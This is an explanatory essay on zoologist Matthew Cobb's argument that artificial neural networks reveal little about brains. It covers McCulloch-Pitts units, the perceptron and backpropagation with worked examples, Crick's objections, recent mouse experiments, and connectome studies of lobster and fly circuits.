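# Matthew Cobb on artificial neural networks and biological brains

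## 1943 to the 1960s: a mistaken theory of neurons and the first artificial networks

Matthew Cobb is a British zoologist and historian of science, and an emeritus professor at the University of Manchester. Much of his research has been on the sense of smell in fruit-fly maggots. He wrote *The Idea of the Brain* (2020), a history of how people have explained the brain by comparing it with the technology of their day, and a 2025 biography of Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who later turned to neuroscience. Cobb holds that artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, are built and trained so differently from nervous systems that their success is no evidence of how brains work. He also argues that a mistaken theory of the brain helped to produce the modern computer. He has made this historical argument at some length, whereas most of his remarks on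 AI are short and come from interviews.

### Neurons and artificial units

A neuron is a nerve cell. It typically receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own signal down a long fibre called the axon. In most neurons that signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse that happens either in full or not at all. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*.

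An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units joined by adjustable numbers. These numbers, called weights, set how strongly one unit affects another. A unit multiplies each incoming value by its weight, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. A negative weight lowers the sum, roughly as an inhibitory synapse makes a neuron less likely to fire. Programmers usually arrange the units in layers, each taking its input from the layer before. Learning means changing the weights. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. A large language model is a very large network that engineers train first to predict text, then usually to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nothing in such a program physically corresponds to an axon. Mitchell Ostrow, a computational neuroscience student at MIT, described it to Quanta Magazine as "basically just linear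 algebra" plus some nonlinear steps.

### The model of 1943

The artificial unit goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, published in 1943 by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts. They started from the fact that a spike is all-or-none, just as a statement is either true or false. So they treated a neuron's firing at a given moment as a true statement about what had excited it, and asked what a net of such neurons could compute.

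Textbooks now give their unit in this form, where the inputs $x$ are 0 or 1, the weights are $w$ and the threshold is $\theta$:

$$y = 1 \text{ if } w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n \geq \theta, \text{ otherwise } y = 0$$

Take two inputs, each with weight 1. The threshold alone then decides which logical operation the unit performs.

| First input | Second input | Sum | Output, threshold 2 (AND) | Output, threshold 1 (OR) |
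|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The 1943 version had no adjustable weights. A neuron fired when a fixed number of its synapses were active at once, so an axon with two synapses on a cell counted twice. One active inhibitory synapse was enough to stop the cell from firing. Inhibition therefore provided NOT, which AND and OR cannot express, and combining the three operations makes it possible to build nets of considerable complexity.

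McCulloch and Pitts described a net of a few neurons that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object touched briefly to the skin causes a flash of heat, while one held there feels only cold. In their net, the "heat" neuron fires if the warmth receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and had fallen silent by the next step. The "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor has been active for two steps running. This does not show that the skin and spinal cord work this way, and McCulloch and Pitts noted that other assumptions would have produced the same illusion with a different net.

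Cobb told Quanta Magazine that this framework is "complete rubbish" as an account of the nervous system. In *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* (2021), he called it "influential but mistaken". The milder verdict seems fairer, because McCulloch and Pitts knew they were simplifying. For example, their calculus assumed that the structure of the net never changes, though they knew that animals learn. They proved that a fixed net with loops can stand in for one whose synapses alter, but warned that neither of them considered the stand-in "a factual explanation". Cobb's criticism does apply to what they presented as physiology, an all-or-none neuron that fires when the number of active synapses reaches a fixed threshold. It also applies to their assumption that the position of a synapse on the cell makes no difference.

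### Von Neumann and the computer

In the podcast episode *Why has the brain always been our hardest puzzle*, Cobb told the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025) that in 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann asked the US government for vast sums to build a computer, and promised that it would be like the brain. Von Neumann thought he knew how the brain was wired because he had read McCulloch and Pitts. Cobb said the two were wrong about nervous systems, but that the idea was brilliant and every computer in the world now has that architecture.

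Much in von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, the 1945 plan for a successor to ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, supports Cobb's account. According to the historian Mark Priestley and a co-author, writing in Communications of the ACM, the report's only citation is to the 1943 paper. Von Neumann called the machine's components "organs" and its storage "memory", and he drew its circuits in a notation of abstract neurons. In lecture notes from later that year, he gave more than twice as much space to "The Logic of Pitts" as to Alan Turing's theoretical machines, and used neuron symbols to draw a memory chain, a counter and a circuit for adding binary numbers. One listener, the mathematician Calvin Mooers, recalled that his team was not ready for a talk on computer design in the language of nerve cells.

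The historical record offers much less support for Cobb's account of the architecture itself. A machine with the von Neumann architecture fetches instructions from memory, decodes them and carries them out through one arithmetic unit, with one connection to the memory that holds both program and data. A McCulloch-Pitts net is not arranged this way; all its units can act at every step. Priestley and his co-author conclude that the neuron notation was a convenient way to describe digital logic and did not inspire the architecture. Claude Shannon had already shown, without drawing on biology, that digital circuits and logical propositions are equivalent. Even the adding circuit in von Neumann's lecture closely resembles one that ENIAC's engineers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, were patenting at the time. Historians still argue about how much of the design was von Neumann's.

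The 1943 theory gave von Neumann a language and seems to have excited him a good deal. This evidence fits Cobb's 2021 statement that von Neumann's work was "inspired by the logical concepts" of McCulloch and Pitts, but not the claim on the podcast that their wiring is in every computer.

The more modest history is enough to support Cobb's argument. McCulloch and Pitts proved theorems about idealised units. Electronic valves that switch cleanly on and off satisfy the theorems' assumptions, so the theorems hold for a machine built from them even if no animal has ever had such a cell. A theory can therefore be false of brains and still be useful to someone building a computer. By the same reasoning, a working computer shows that valves meet the assumptions, but not whether neurons do. Cobb takes a similar view of AI, holding that the success of an artificial network is not, by itself, a reason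 to think that brains work like it. This removes one reason for believing that the two are alike, but establishing that they differ requires studying nerves.

### A unit that learns

The 1943 model also led to artificial neural networks. McCulloch, Pitts and von Neumann wanted to carry out logic with neurons, but Priestley and his co-author point out that later researchers took up neural networks to get away from logic and symbols.

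The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt publicised his perceptron in 1958. The New York Times called it an "electronic 'brain'", and Rosenblatt said it was the first machine capable of having an original idea. Its abilities were modest. It read holes punched in a card and predicted whether the next would fall on the left or the right, answering with a 0 or a 1. Its innovation was that nobody had to set the weights by hand. Rosenblatt drew on the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that use strengthens the pathways between neurons.

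In its usual textbook form the perceptron's rule is short. After each answer, add to every weight the following amount:

$$(\text{correct answer} - \text{given answer}) \times \text{input}$$

If the answer was right, the bracket is zero and the weights don't change. If the unit should have fired but didn't, the weights on its active inputs go up by 1. If it fired when it shouldn't have, they go down by 1.

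Training can turn the AND unit from the table, with both weights at 1 and the threshold at 2, into an OR unit by changing only the weights. When the inputs are 1 and 0, the sum is 1, so the unit outputs 0. The correct output is 1, so the first weight rises to 2. When the inputs are 0 and 1, the unit is wrong again, and the second weight rises to 2. After these two corrections, either input alone reaches the threshold, while two zeros still give 0, so the unit performs OR.

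A single unit cannot do some simple tasks, whatever its weights. For example, it cannot be made to fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It has to stay silent when both are off, so the threshold must be above zero. Each weight alone must reach that threshold, yet the two added together must fall short of it, which is impossible. Adding a layer solves the problem. One unit computes OR, another computes AND, and a third fires when the OR unit is on and the AND unit is off. McCulloch and Pitts could have drawn this network by hand, but Rosenblatt's rule could not train it, because the rule compares an answer with the correct answer, and nobody has specified correct answers for the units in the middle. Backpropagation later solved this by working backwards from the network's final error to a correction for every weight. In the meantime, work on perceptrons faded, which Quanta Magazine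 attributes to weak computers and a lack of money.

Network design in these years also drew on some sound biology, not only on the mistaken theory of 1943. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex features, beginning with lines. A simplified version of this arrangement is at the core of convolutional neural networks, which identify objects in pictures by detecting edges first and then larger shapes.

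### What nerves do instead

Cobb's evidence against the 1943 model begins with work from the 1920s, when the Cambridge physiologist Edgar Adrian recorded the spikes of single nerve fibres. As Cobb described it to Eagleman, Adrian took a frog's muscle with its stretch-sensitive neuron attached and hung heavier and heavier weights on it. Each spike was all-or-none, as McCulloch and Pitts would later assume, but the number of spikes per second changed with the load. This is called a frequency code because the rate of spikes represents the strength of the stimulus.

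McCulloch knew about frequency coding. In *Information in the Head* he wrote that certain fibres from the eye fire at a frequency roughly proportional to the logarithm of the light's intensity. A frequency code does not strictly contradict the 1943 unit, which can produce a run of ones and zeros over successive steps, with more ones for a stronger stimulus. But it weakens the idea that each firing amounts to a true statement. A physiologist can learn almost nothing about the load on the muscle from one spike in Adrian's frog, and has to count spikes over a period of time to work it out.

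Cobb's other example is a neuron in the maggot, the animal he studies, that signals when the body has stretched too far. He told Quanta Magazine that this neuron has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and that it fires more the further the body stretches. The magazine described this as "analog, not binary".

Cobb's numbers are hard to match to a particular cell. Greaney, Wreden and Heckscher (2023), in *Distinctive features of the central synaptic organization of Drosophila larval proprioceptors*, mapped the synapses of 34 neurons that sense the posture and movement of a fruit-fly maggot's body. Only one of the six types they studied is a known stretch receptor. The 34 cells have just 38 input synapses between them, and no cell in the first abdominal segment has more than five. Cobb did not name his neuron, so he may have meant another sensory cell or one deeper in the nervous system. Figures like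 his would be ordinary in the maggot's brain, which has 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses, or about 180 synapses per neuron, according to Axios' *Maggot brain map provides clues about learning* (2023). The 130 and the 200 are probably best taken as an illustration. The argument depends little on the number of inputs, since a McCulloch-Pitts unit can have any number. It depends on the graded response, which Adrian had already shown in frogs.

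David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured the gap between a neuron and an artificial unit more directly in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They fed synaptic input to a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex and trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when the simulated neuron would spike. The networks needed five to eight layers to imitate it well. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulated synapses, a network with a single layer between input and output was enough.

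This result is narrower than the common summary that a neuron is worth five to eight layers, because the target was a simulation and the number of layers depends on the type of network and on how exact the imitation has to be. The experiment doesn't show how much of the cell's complexity a brain uses, and it doesn't address how neurons learn. It does support Cobb on one point, which is that comparing the number of units in a network with the number of neurons in a brain is the wrong way to compare the two. It also partly supports his opponents, because a large enough collection of crude units did reproduce the behaviour of the complicated cell.

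In *Dmitri Chklovskii outlines how single neurons may act as their own optimal feedback controllers*, an interview published by Middlebrooks (2025), the neuroscientist Chklovskii goes further than Cobb. He argues that real neurons are "smarter than the McCulloch and Pitts neurons" and may use their outputs to influence the inputs they later receive. This proposal about what neurons are for is much less settled than Adrian's code.

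Defenders of artificial networks can reasonably reply that the contrast between binary and analogue is out of date. Few units in current networks output only 0 or 1. A common type outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise, so inputs of 0.3 and 0.9, each with weight 1, give an output of 1.2. Researchers often interpret this value as a firing rate. On that interpretation, a modern unit can easily represent a stretch neuron that fires faster as the body lengthens. In a 1990 article quoted in *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland held both that a neuron's response is analogue and that the neuron is a "comparatively simple" processor.

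This reply mostly answers the maggot objection to present-day AI, but not to the theory of 1943. It answers the cortical neuron objection less well, because a single number for the firing rate leaves out the timing of individual spikes and what happens among the synapses on the cell's branches, where the NMDA receptors made the simulated neuron so hard to imitate.

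## The 1980s: Francis Crick's objection to how artificial networks learn

A group of researchers in and around San Diego finally developed a way to train networks with middle layers. Francis Crick, who had moved into neuroscience in the mid-1970s, belonged to the group and became one of its sharpest critics.

The group called its approach parallel distributed processing. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of the group's 1986 book, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton described models made of many simple units that excite and inhibit one another at the same time. One of their examples was a hand reaching for a small knob beside a coffee mug. The movement has to suit the mug, the knob and the starting position of the arm at once. Neurons are slow, so a brain that dealt with such constraints one by one would take far too long, yet people get faster when they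 have more constraints to go on.

In Why Evolution Is True's *My brief interview of Matthew Cobb about his new biography* (2026), Cobb said that Crick played "a fundamental part" in the research on neural networks that led to today's large language models. He noted that Crick had collaborated with Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield, who won the 2024 physics Nobel for their research on such networks in the 1980s. He also said that Crick made no great breakthrough in neuroscience but helped to change how people did it. "Fundamental" seems fair if it refers to Crick's work as a promoter and critic, but generous if it means he was an inventor. Crick wrote one chapter of the 1986 book with C. Asanuma, but Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the learning algorithm.

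### The past-tense model

Cobb's example of what excited people at the time is a small program that learned the past tenses of English verbs. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, another chapter of the 1986 book, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to produce the sound of a verb's past tense from the sound of its stem. The network had no list of words and no rule about adding "-ed". They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, mostly regular. When they tested it on 86 verbs it had not been trained on, it got most of the sounds right.

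The network's mistakes attracted more attention than its successes. When its training expanded to include the 410 verbs, it began adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, and it recovered only with further training. Children go through a similar phase. On Eagleman's podcast, Cobb gave the example of a program that answers "goed" even after being told "went".

In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique. They argued that the childlike phase came from the training schedule, which suddenly added many regular verbs, whereas children experience no such sudden increase. The network also made errors that no child makes, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Since it received only sounds, it could not learn that "ring" becomes "rang" while "wring" becomes "wrung". Some 25 years later, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won, but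 held that the model's core ideas had spread widely through the study of language.

The critique supports Cobb's general position, since two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. But Crick's best-known objection, to backpropagation, does not apply well to the past-tense model. McConville and Thompson (2012) point out in *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* that the model had no hidden units (units between input and output). It learned by a version of Rosenblatt's perceptron rule and did not need backpropagation.

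### Backpropagation in a chain of two weights

The simplest network that shows the method has one input, one middle unit and one output, and each unit passes on its weighted input unchanged. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 0.4. The correct output, or target, is 1.

Running the network forwards gives

$$\text{middle} = 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5, \qquad \text{output} = 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$$

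The usual measure of error is half the squared difference between output and target, here $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 - 1)^2 = 0.32$. The aim is to find each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which this error would change if that weight rose slightly.

The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. The error changes with the output at a rate of $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$, so raising the output would reduce it. The output depends on the second weight multiplied by the middle unit's value, which gives

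$$\text{gradient of second weight} = -0.8 \times 0.5 = -0.4$$

The first weight affects the output only through the second, so its gradient has to include the second weight's value:

$$\text{gradient of first weight} = -0.8 \times \mathbf{0.4} \times 1 = -0.32$$

(This is the same size as the error only by coincidence.) The program then moves each weight against its gradient by an amount that depends on the learning rate, here 0.5. The first weight rises by 0.16 to 0.66 and the second by 0.2 to 0.6. The output almost doubles, to $0.66 \times 0.6 = 0.396$, and after four corrections in all it reaches 0.99. In a deep network the program does the same for every weight, working backward one layer at a time and using the results from each layer to calculate those for the layer before it.

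The 0.4 in bold is hard to account for in a brain. In a computer, the second weight is a number in memory that the program can read at any time. In a brain, it would correspond to the strength of a synapse on another cell, and there is no known way for the first synapse to get that value. Computational neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Daniel Yamins of Stanford said in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* (2021) that a neuron may have access to its own synaptic weights but not to another neuron's.

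### What Crick objected to

In the Nature paper *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) granted that the new algorithms had remarkable properties and seemed to promise a fresh approach to the brain. But he objected that most of the networks were "unrealistic in important respects". On learning, he wrote that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation".

Talking to Eagleman, Cobb explained the objection mainly in terms of direction. In the program, he said, the signal comes back up through the same connections. An axon normally carries spikes in only one direction, with no matching return path for errors. The many fibres running from later areas of the cortex back to earlier ones don't by themselves solve this. They are separate axons with their own synapses, and exact backpropagation would require the strengths of those synapses to match the forward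 ones, which is the weight transport problem again.

Quanta Magazine lists other difficulties that neuroscientists have raised. Backpropagation alternates between a forward phase and a backward phase, which is easy to program but awkward for neurons, which are always active. It can also require information from distant parts of the network, whereas a neuron has access only to its neighbours. Finally, it needs a target to learn from, but Pieter Roelfsema of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience observed that the brain has no teacher to tell each neuron in the motor cortex whether it should be on or off.

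The modellers' attitude also annoyed Crick. In a 1993 recording, Web of Stories' *Interest in the brain generates many questionable theories*, he complained of theorists who learn a little about the brain, apply their own expertise to it and don't much care how to test the result. He still thought parallel distributed processing was "more brain-like" than conventional programming and more likely to be useful.

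Crick's San Diego colleagues had already partly answered him in 1986, when McClelland and colleagues wrote that they were cognitive scientists and that likeness to the brain was not the main attraction of their models. They judged the models first as psychology, while Crick was judging them as neuroscience. But in the same chapter they also attributed people's advantage over computers to the basic architecture of the brain. Since that is a claim about biology, Crick was entitled to ask for biological evidence.

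Cobb told Eagleman that Crick became "very irate" with his friends over this and was "clearly right". He said that there "isn't any backprop" in the brain. He acknowledged that people have found workarounds, but insisted that brains do not work that way. Whether he is right about that depends on the workarounds, which he did not describe.

### Learning without copying the weights

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind and his colleagues found a crude solution to the weight transport problem. They replaced the forward weights in the backward calculation with fixed random numbers, and the network still learned.

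The two-weight chain shows how this can happen. Suppose the backward step uses −0.3 instead of the second weight's true value of 0.4, so that even the sign is wrong. The first weight now moves in the wrong direction, and after five corrections the output has fallen below zero. But the middle unit has also become negative, and because the second weight's correction is proportional to the middle unit's value, the second weight begins to fall and eventually turns negative too. The output is then positive, because it is the product of two negatives, and it reaches 0.99 on the thirteenth correction. The method is called "feedback alignment" because the second weight has changed sign to agree with the arbitrary number used in the backward step.

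The difference between thirteen corrections and four is small here, but it grows with the size of the problem. Quanta Magazine reported that feedback alignment needs much more data than backpropagation in deeper networks and on larger tasks. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes a more recent method meant to make the two sets of connections match. The method uses random fluctuations in the activity of artificial neurons to detect where connections are asymmetric, so that distant synapses can align without communicating directly.

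Predictive coding starts from a theory of perception. Each layer of the network predicts the activity of the layer below, and neighbouring units can use the error in that prediction to adjust their connections. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that such a network can approximate backpropagation using only local changes at its synapses. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the activity settles, errors spread through the network as they do in backpropagation, but the weight changes are identical to those of backpropagation only under an extra assumption. Settling also takes time. Beren Millidge, who works on these networks, told Quanta Magazine that nobody facing a leaping tiger can wait for 100 rounds of messages up and down the brain.

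Roelfsema's group tried to explain how the brain could learn without a teacher. In its model, attention marks the neurons responsible for an action, and a brain-wide release of dopamine then signals whether the result was better than expected. Only the marked neurons change their synapses. Roelfsema said that the mathematics is essentially the same as that of backpropagation, and that training takes only two to three times as long.

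By 2020 enough of these schemes existed for Lillicrap, Hinton and three colleagues to defend the general idea in *Backpropagation and the brain*. They suggested that feedback connections change the activity of neurons, and that this change could serve as the error signal, so the brain would need no separate channel for errors.

This work answers the claim that nothing like backpropagation could run on neurons. It is weaker evidence about how brains learn, because the modellers set out to reproduce backpropagation and chose assumptions to suit that goal. The substitutes have also had mixed results in practice. According to *Local processors*, a 2026 article on dendrites and AI, feedback alignment and several other alternatives have yet to match backpropagation at classifying images from the large ImageNet dataset or at large-scale language modelling.

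### Evidence from mice

The best experiment so far comes from Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT, which published it in Nature in February 2026. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, researchers usually don't know what any one neuron contributes to a behaviour, so they don't know what a correct teaching signal for that neuron would look like. Harnett's team avoided this problem by deciding the contributions themselves. They connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a computer, which turned the cells' activity into a visual display and delivered a sugary reward when the pattern was right. The right pattern required some of the neurons to become more active and others less.

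The mice learned the task within a week while Valerio Francioni watched the neurons' dendrites and cell bodies under a microscope. The two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites, and when the researchers blocked those signals, the mice failed to learn.

This is a difficulty for the sceptics, many of whom had doubted that brains could send individual neurons such precise instructions. The experimenters had chosen the second weight in the two-weight chain, positive for some cells and negative for others, and had put it in a computer outside the animal. Each cell's dendrites still received signals that suited the sign of its weight. No synapse could have passed that information back, so the mouse's brain must have worked it out some other way, presumably from the display and the rewards. The weight transport problem rules out one route to a tailored error signal, but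 apparently there are others.

The experiment does not show errors passing backwards from layer to layer, the process that gives backpropagation its name. The chosen neurons controlled the display directly, so they were in effect the output layer. Harnett treats the resemblance to backpropagation as an open question.

Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, looked for the learning rule at the synapse itself. Their hypothesis is that the brain first makes a prediction and then registers the outcome, and that each synapse changes according to the difference:

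$$\text{change} = (\text{sender} \times \text{receiver})_{\text{outcome}} - (\text{sender} \times \text{receiver})_{\text{prediction}}$$

This local rule approximates backpropagation if outcomes reverberate through a network whose connections run both ways. It differs from Hebb's rule, in which a synapse strengthens when the cells on either side of it are active together. If low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2, the local rule gives $4 - 1 = 3$ for a rise from low to high, −3 for a fall, and zero for steady activity at either level. Hebb's rule, in its simplest form, predicts the greatest strengthening when activity stays high throughout.

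The researchers tested this on slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. They stimulated the cells on both sides of the synapses for 200 milliseconds at a time and repeated the pattern ten times. About half an hour later, the synapses that had gone from low to high activity were 42% stronger on average, and those that had gone from high to low were 27% weaker. Steady activity, whether low or high, produced no significant change.

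This result is striking evidence against the simple version of Hebb's rule. Jang and colleagues also present it as critical support for the idea that the neocortex, the large outer part of a mammal's brain, learns by backpropagation. This goes too far. The slices came from the hippocampus of mice 16 to 18 days old, and the experimenters' electrodes produced the rise and fall in activity. The synapses followed the rule the theory needs, but they had no task or error to learn from.

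In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, Randall O'Reilly (2026), one of the researchers, blames Crick's paper for a lasting belief that backpropagation is incompatible with biology, and argues that nothing else is known to be powerful enough. But the success of backpropagation in machines can't settle how brains learn, because evolution may have found a method that engineers have not.

The defenders also disagree about what to look for. Max and colleagues propose that some neurons in the cortex carry errors while others represent what is there, and they cite recordings of mismatch-responsive neurons in several species. O'Reilly finds no good evidence for this separation and thinks the error exists only as a change in activity over time. The two proposed circuits differ enough that evidence for one would often count against the other.

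Brains also seem to learn in more than one way. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a mechanism that works over longer timescales than Hebb's. O'Reilly explains rapid learning in the hippocampus, where a surge of voltage in a neuron's outer dendrites leaves a trace for several seconds. This trace allows synapses to change in response to something that happens later. By contrast, the chain above needed four corrections to learn one number.

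Artificial networks also depend on engineers to set up their learning by choosing the measure of error and the procedure for reducing it. Qianli Liao, who works with Harnett and Tomaso Poggio at MIT, points out that a brain has no outside designer and has to organise itself. Michalowski (2026) reports in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* that Liao and his colleagues have built a network that starts with random connections and a few simple rules and develops its own means of learning. They think a model's ability to do this is a better test of its biological plausibility than its performance.

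The evidence shows that brains could approximate backpropagation, and that mouse cortex has teaching signals suited to individual neurons, which an approximation would need. It doesn't yet show that brains do approximate it. Cobb is probably right if he means the 1986 algorithm. Even Yoshua Bengio, who has spent years developing alternatives, told Quanta Magazine that backpropagation taken "to the letter" seems impossible for a brain. If Cobb also means to dismiss the approximations, he is more certain than the experiments justify.

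Yamins and his colleagues have suggested a way to find out. They analysed 1,056 artificial networks that learned by different rules, and could identify each network's rule from how the activity of a small sample of its units changed during training. Similar recordings from a monkey's brain might narrow down the candidates.

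## 2020 and 2021: wiring, chemistry, bodies and energy

Even a complete account of how a brain changes its connections would not explain what those connections do. Cobb argues in *The Idea of the Brain* (2020), and again in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, that knowing a brain's parts and how they connect is not enough to explain it.

In the book, Cobb also complains that neuroscience has plenty of data but few new ideas. American Scientist's review, *Making Sense of the Brain* (2020), quotes him as saying that there has been "no major conceptual innovation" in the overall understanding of the brain for over half a century. The reviewer agrees, but disputes Cobb's suggestion that the comparison with computers may have reached the end of its useful life, arguing that the brain really is a computer in the way that the heart really is a pump. Their disagreement is partly about different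 claims. The reviewer means that the brain computes and has the same limits as any other machine, while Cobb means that a brain and a computer may do the same task by different methods. Both can be right, but researchers would still have to find out what the brain's methods are.

### Simulation and explanation

One ambitious way to find out is to map every connection in a nervous system, which produces a connectome. Researchers published the first connectome, of a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986. Cobb traces the interest in mapping mammalian brains to a 1993 article by Crick and a colleague.

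Cobb's main objection comes from the psychologist Stuart Sutherland. In 1974 Sutherland imagined having the complete wiring diagram of one person's brain, the exact probability of transmission at every synapse, and everything else needed to build a perfect simulation. He argued that even then nobody could claim to understand how the brain worked, because "we would merely have succeeded in simulating its workings".

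Cobb connects this with an argument that Gottfried Leibniz made in the 1710s. A visitor walking around inside a thinking machine, as if it were a mill, would see parts pushing on one another but nothing that explained a perception. The science magazine Undark, in its review of the book, regretted that Cobb had left out the replies to Leibniz. One is Daniel Dennett's suggestion that consciousness might emerge from how the parts are organised, and that people could hope to understand this once they had the right concepts. This is a good reply to Leibniz, but it does not answer Sutherland's argument, because a simulation alone would not provide the right concepts.

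A perfect simulation would still be very useful, because researchers could remove one synapse, run the simulation again and compare the results, which they cannot do with a person. But they would still have to look for an explanation, much as engineers who can read every weight in a language model have to work out what the weights do.

Cobb thinks the wiring-diagram metaphor does no harm as long as people remember that it is inexact. He calls it an error to start with a theory of the human or mammalian brain, and would rather build theory from small networks in which researchers can measure every connection and every cell's activity. In the book he guessed that it would take 50 years to understand a maggot's brain, and in the 2021 paper he expected that applying the resulting theory to humans would be "the work of centuries".

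### The lobster's stomach

Cobb's main example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that moves a lobster's or crab's stomach and is smaller than a maggot's brain. According to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, it contains 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species, and produces two rhythms. The fast one repeats about once a second and the slow one every 5 to 15 seconds. Biologists have known most of the wiring for decades. Cobb argues that this one circuit can produce radically different behaviours, and that very different circuits can produce the same behaviour.

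Neuromodulators are a large part of the reason for the first. These chemicals spread beyond the synapse and change how neurons respond for seconds, minutes or even hours. In the lobster's stomach, they can silence or strengthen a synapse and make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. Depending on which chemicals are present, the rhythm speeds up, slows down or stops, and some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other. The wiring stays the same throughout, and the electron microscope images used to draw connectomes do not show which cells a neuromodulator will affect.

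A textbook AND unit has two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 2, so it fires only when both inputs are active. If a chemical doubles the effect of every synapse, either input can reach the threshold alone, and the unit performs OR even though its wiring hasn't changed.

This example also shows that an artificial network can include something like neuromodulation, in this case by multiplying the weights by one extra number. Scientists disagree about how much of neuromodulation a network can imitate. Some chemicals affect an animal's behaviour differently depending on which branch of a neuron releases them, and the neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network". Srikanth Ramaswamy of Newcastle University, who calls neuromodulators "the master switches in the brain", is more hopeful. He thinks programmers can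 create algorithmic equivalents of the molecules, and his team has proposed that this would help networks to keep learning.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated Cobb's other claim, that different circuits can produce the same behaviour. In the fast rhythm, a pacemaker group of neurons fires a burst that inhibits two kinds of follower neuron, known as LP and PY. As the inhibition wears off the followers rebound, LP first and then PY, and the cycle starts again. The researchers modelled this circuit with three cells and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths each and the other three six, and then ran every combination:

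$$(5 \times 5 \times 6) \times (5^4 \times 6^3) = 150 \times 135{,}000 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

Of these model circuits, 4,047,375, or 20%, fired in the right order. The team then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 models, or 2.2% of all the models, all 15 features were within the lobsters' range. These included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak in the successful models, as it is in real lobsters.

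In a less famous experiment with the same models, the researchers kept every synapse at the same strength and changed only the properties of the cells. Some circuits produced the normal rhythm, some fired irregularly, and others reversed the order of LP and PY. This result is worse for wiring diagrams, because the researchers could not have worked out what the circuit did even from a diagram with the exact strength of every synapse. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a 2025 study with 100 versions of a similar model, supports this, finding that altering the cells' own electrical properties disturbed the rhythm more than altering the synapses did.

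All of this comes from models, which can show that many settings would work but not that lobsters use them. Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether a database of simulations could settle how real circuits are built. Prinz and colleagues noted that a real circuit also has to work under many neuromodulators, which might rule out some of their solutions.

Eve Marder, one of the three, does not dismiss wiring, and her own work shows that recordings of activity alone can be as ambiguous as a wiring diagram alone. In *Understanding Brains* (2015) she recalls discovering "to our horror" that nine different circuits were consistent with the recordings she and Judith Eisen had made from three types of lobster neuron. They had to inactivate cells one or two at a time to find the actual circuit.

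Cobb gives two further examples. Worms at the same stage of development respond differently to starvation, which may be partly due to small differences in their connectomes. A human brain under anaesthesia has the same physical connections as when it is awake, but its regions work together differently.

### What fly connectomes have predicted

Cobb ended the 2021 paper by noting that nobody yet understood how the wiring works in the lobster's stomach, the worm or the maggot's brain. Work on adult fruit flies has since made his outlook seem too gloomy in some respects.

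In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network whose connections copied those of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. It had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome did not include each cell type's response speed or resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse. Because cells of the same type shared these values, only 734 numbers were unknown. The researchers found them by using backpropagation to train the network to detect motion in video clips. They used backpropagation to fit a model, so Crick's doubts about whether brains use it don't apply.

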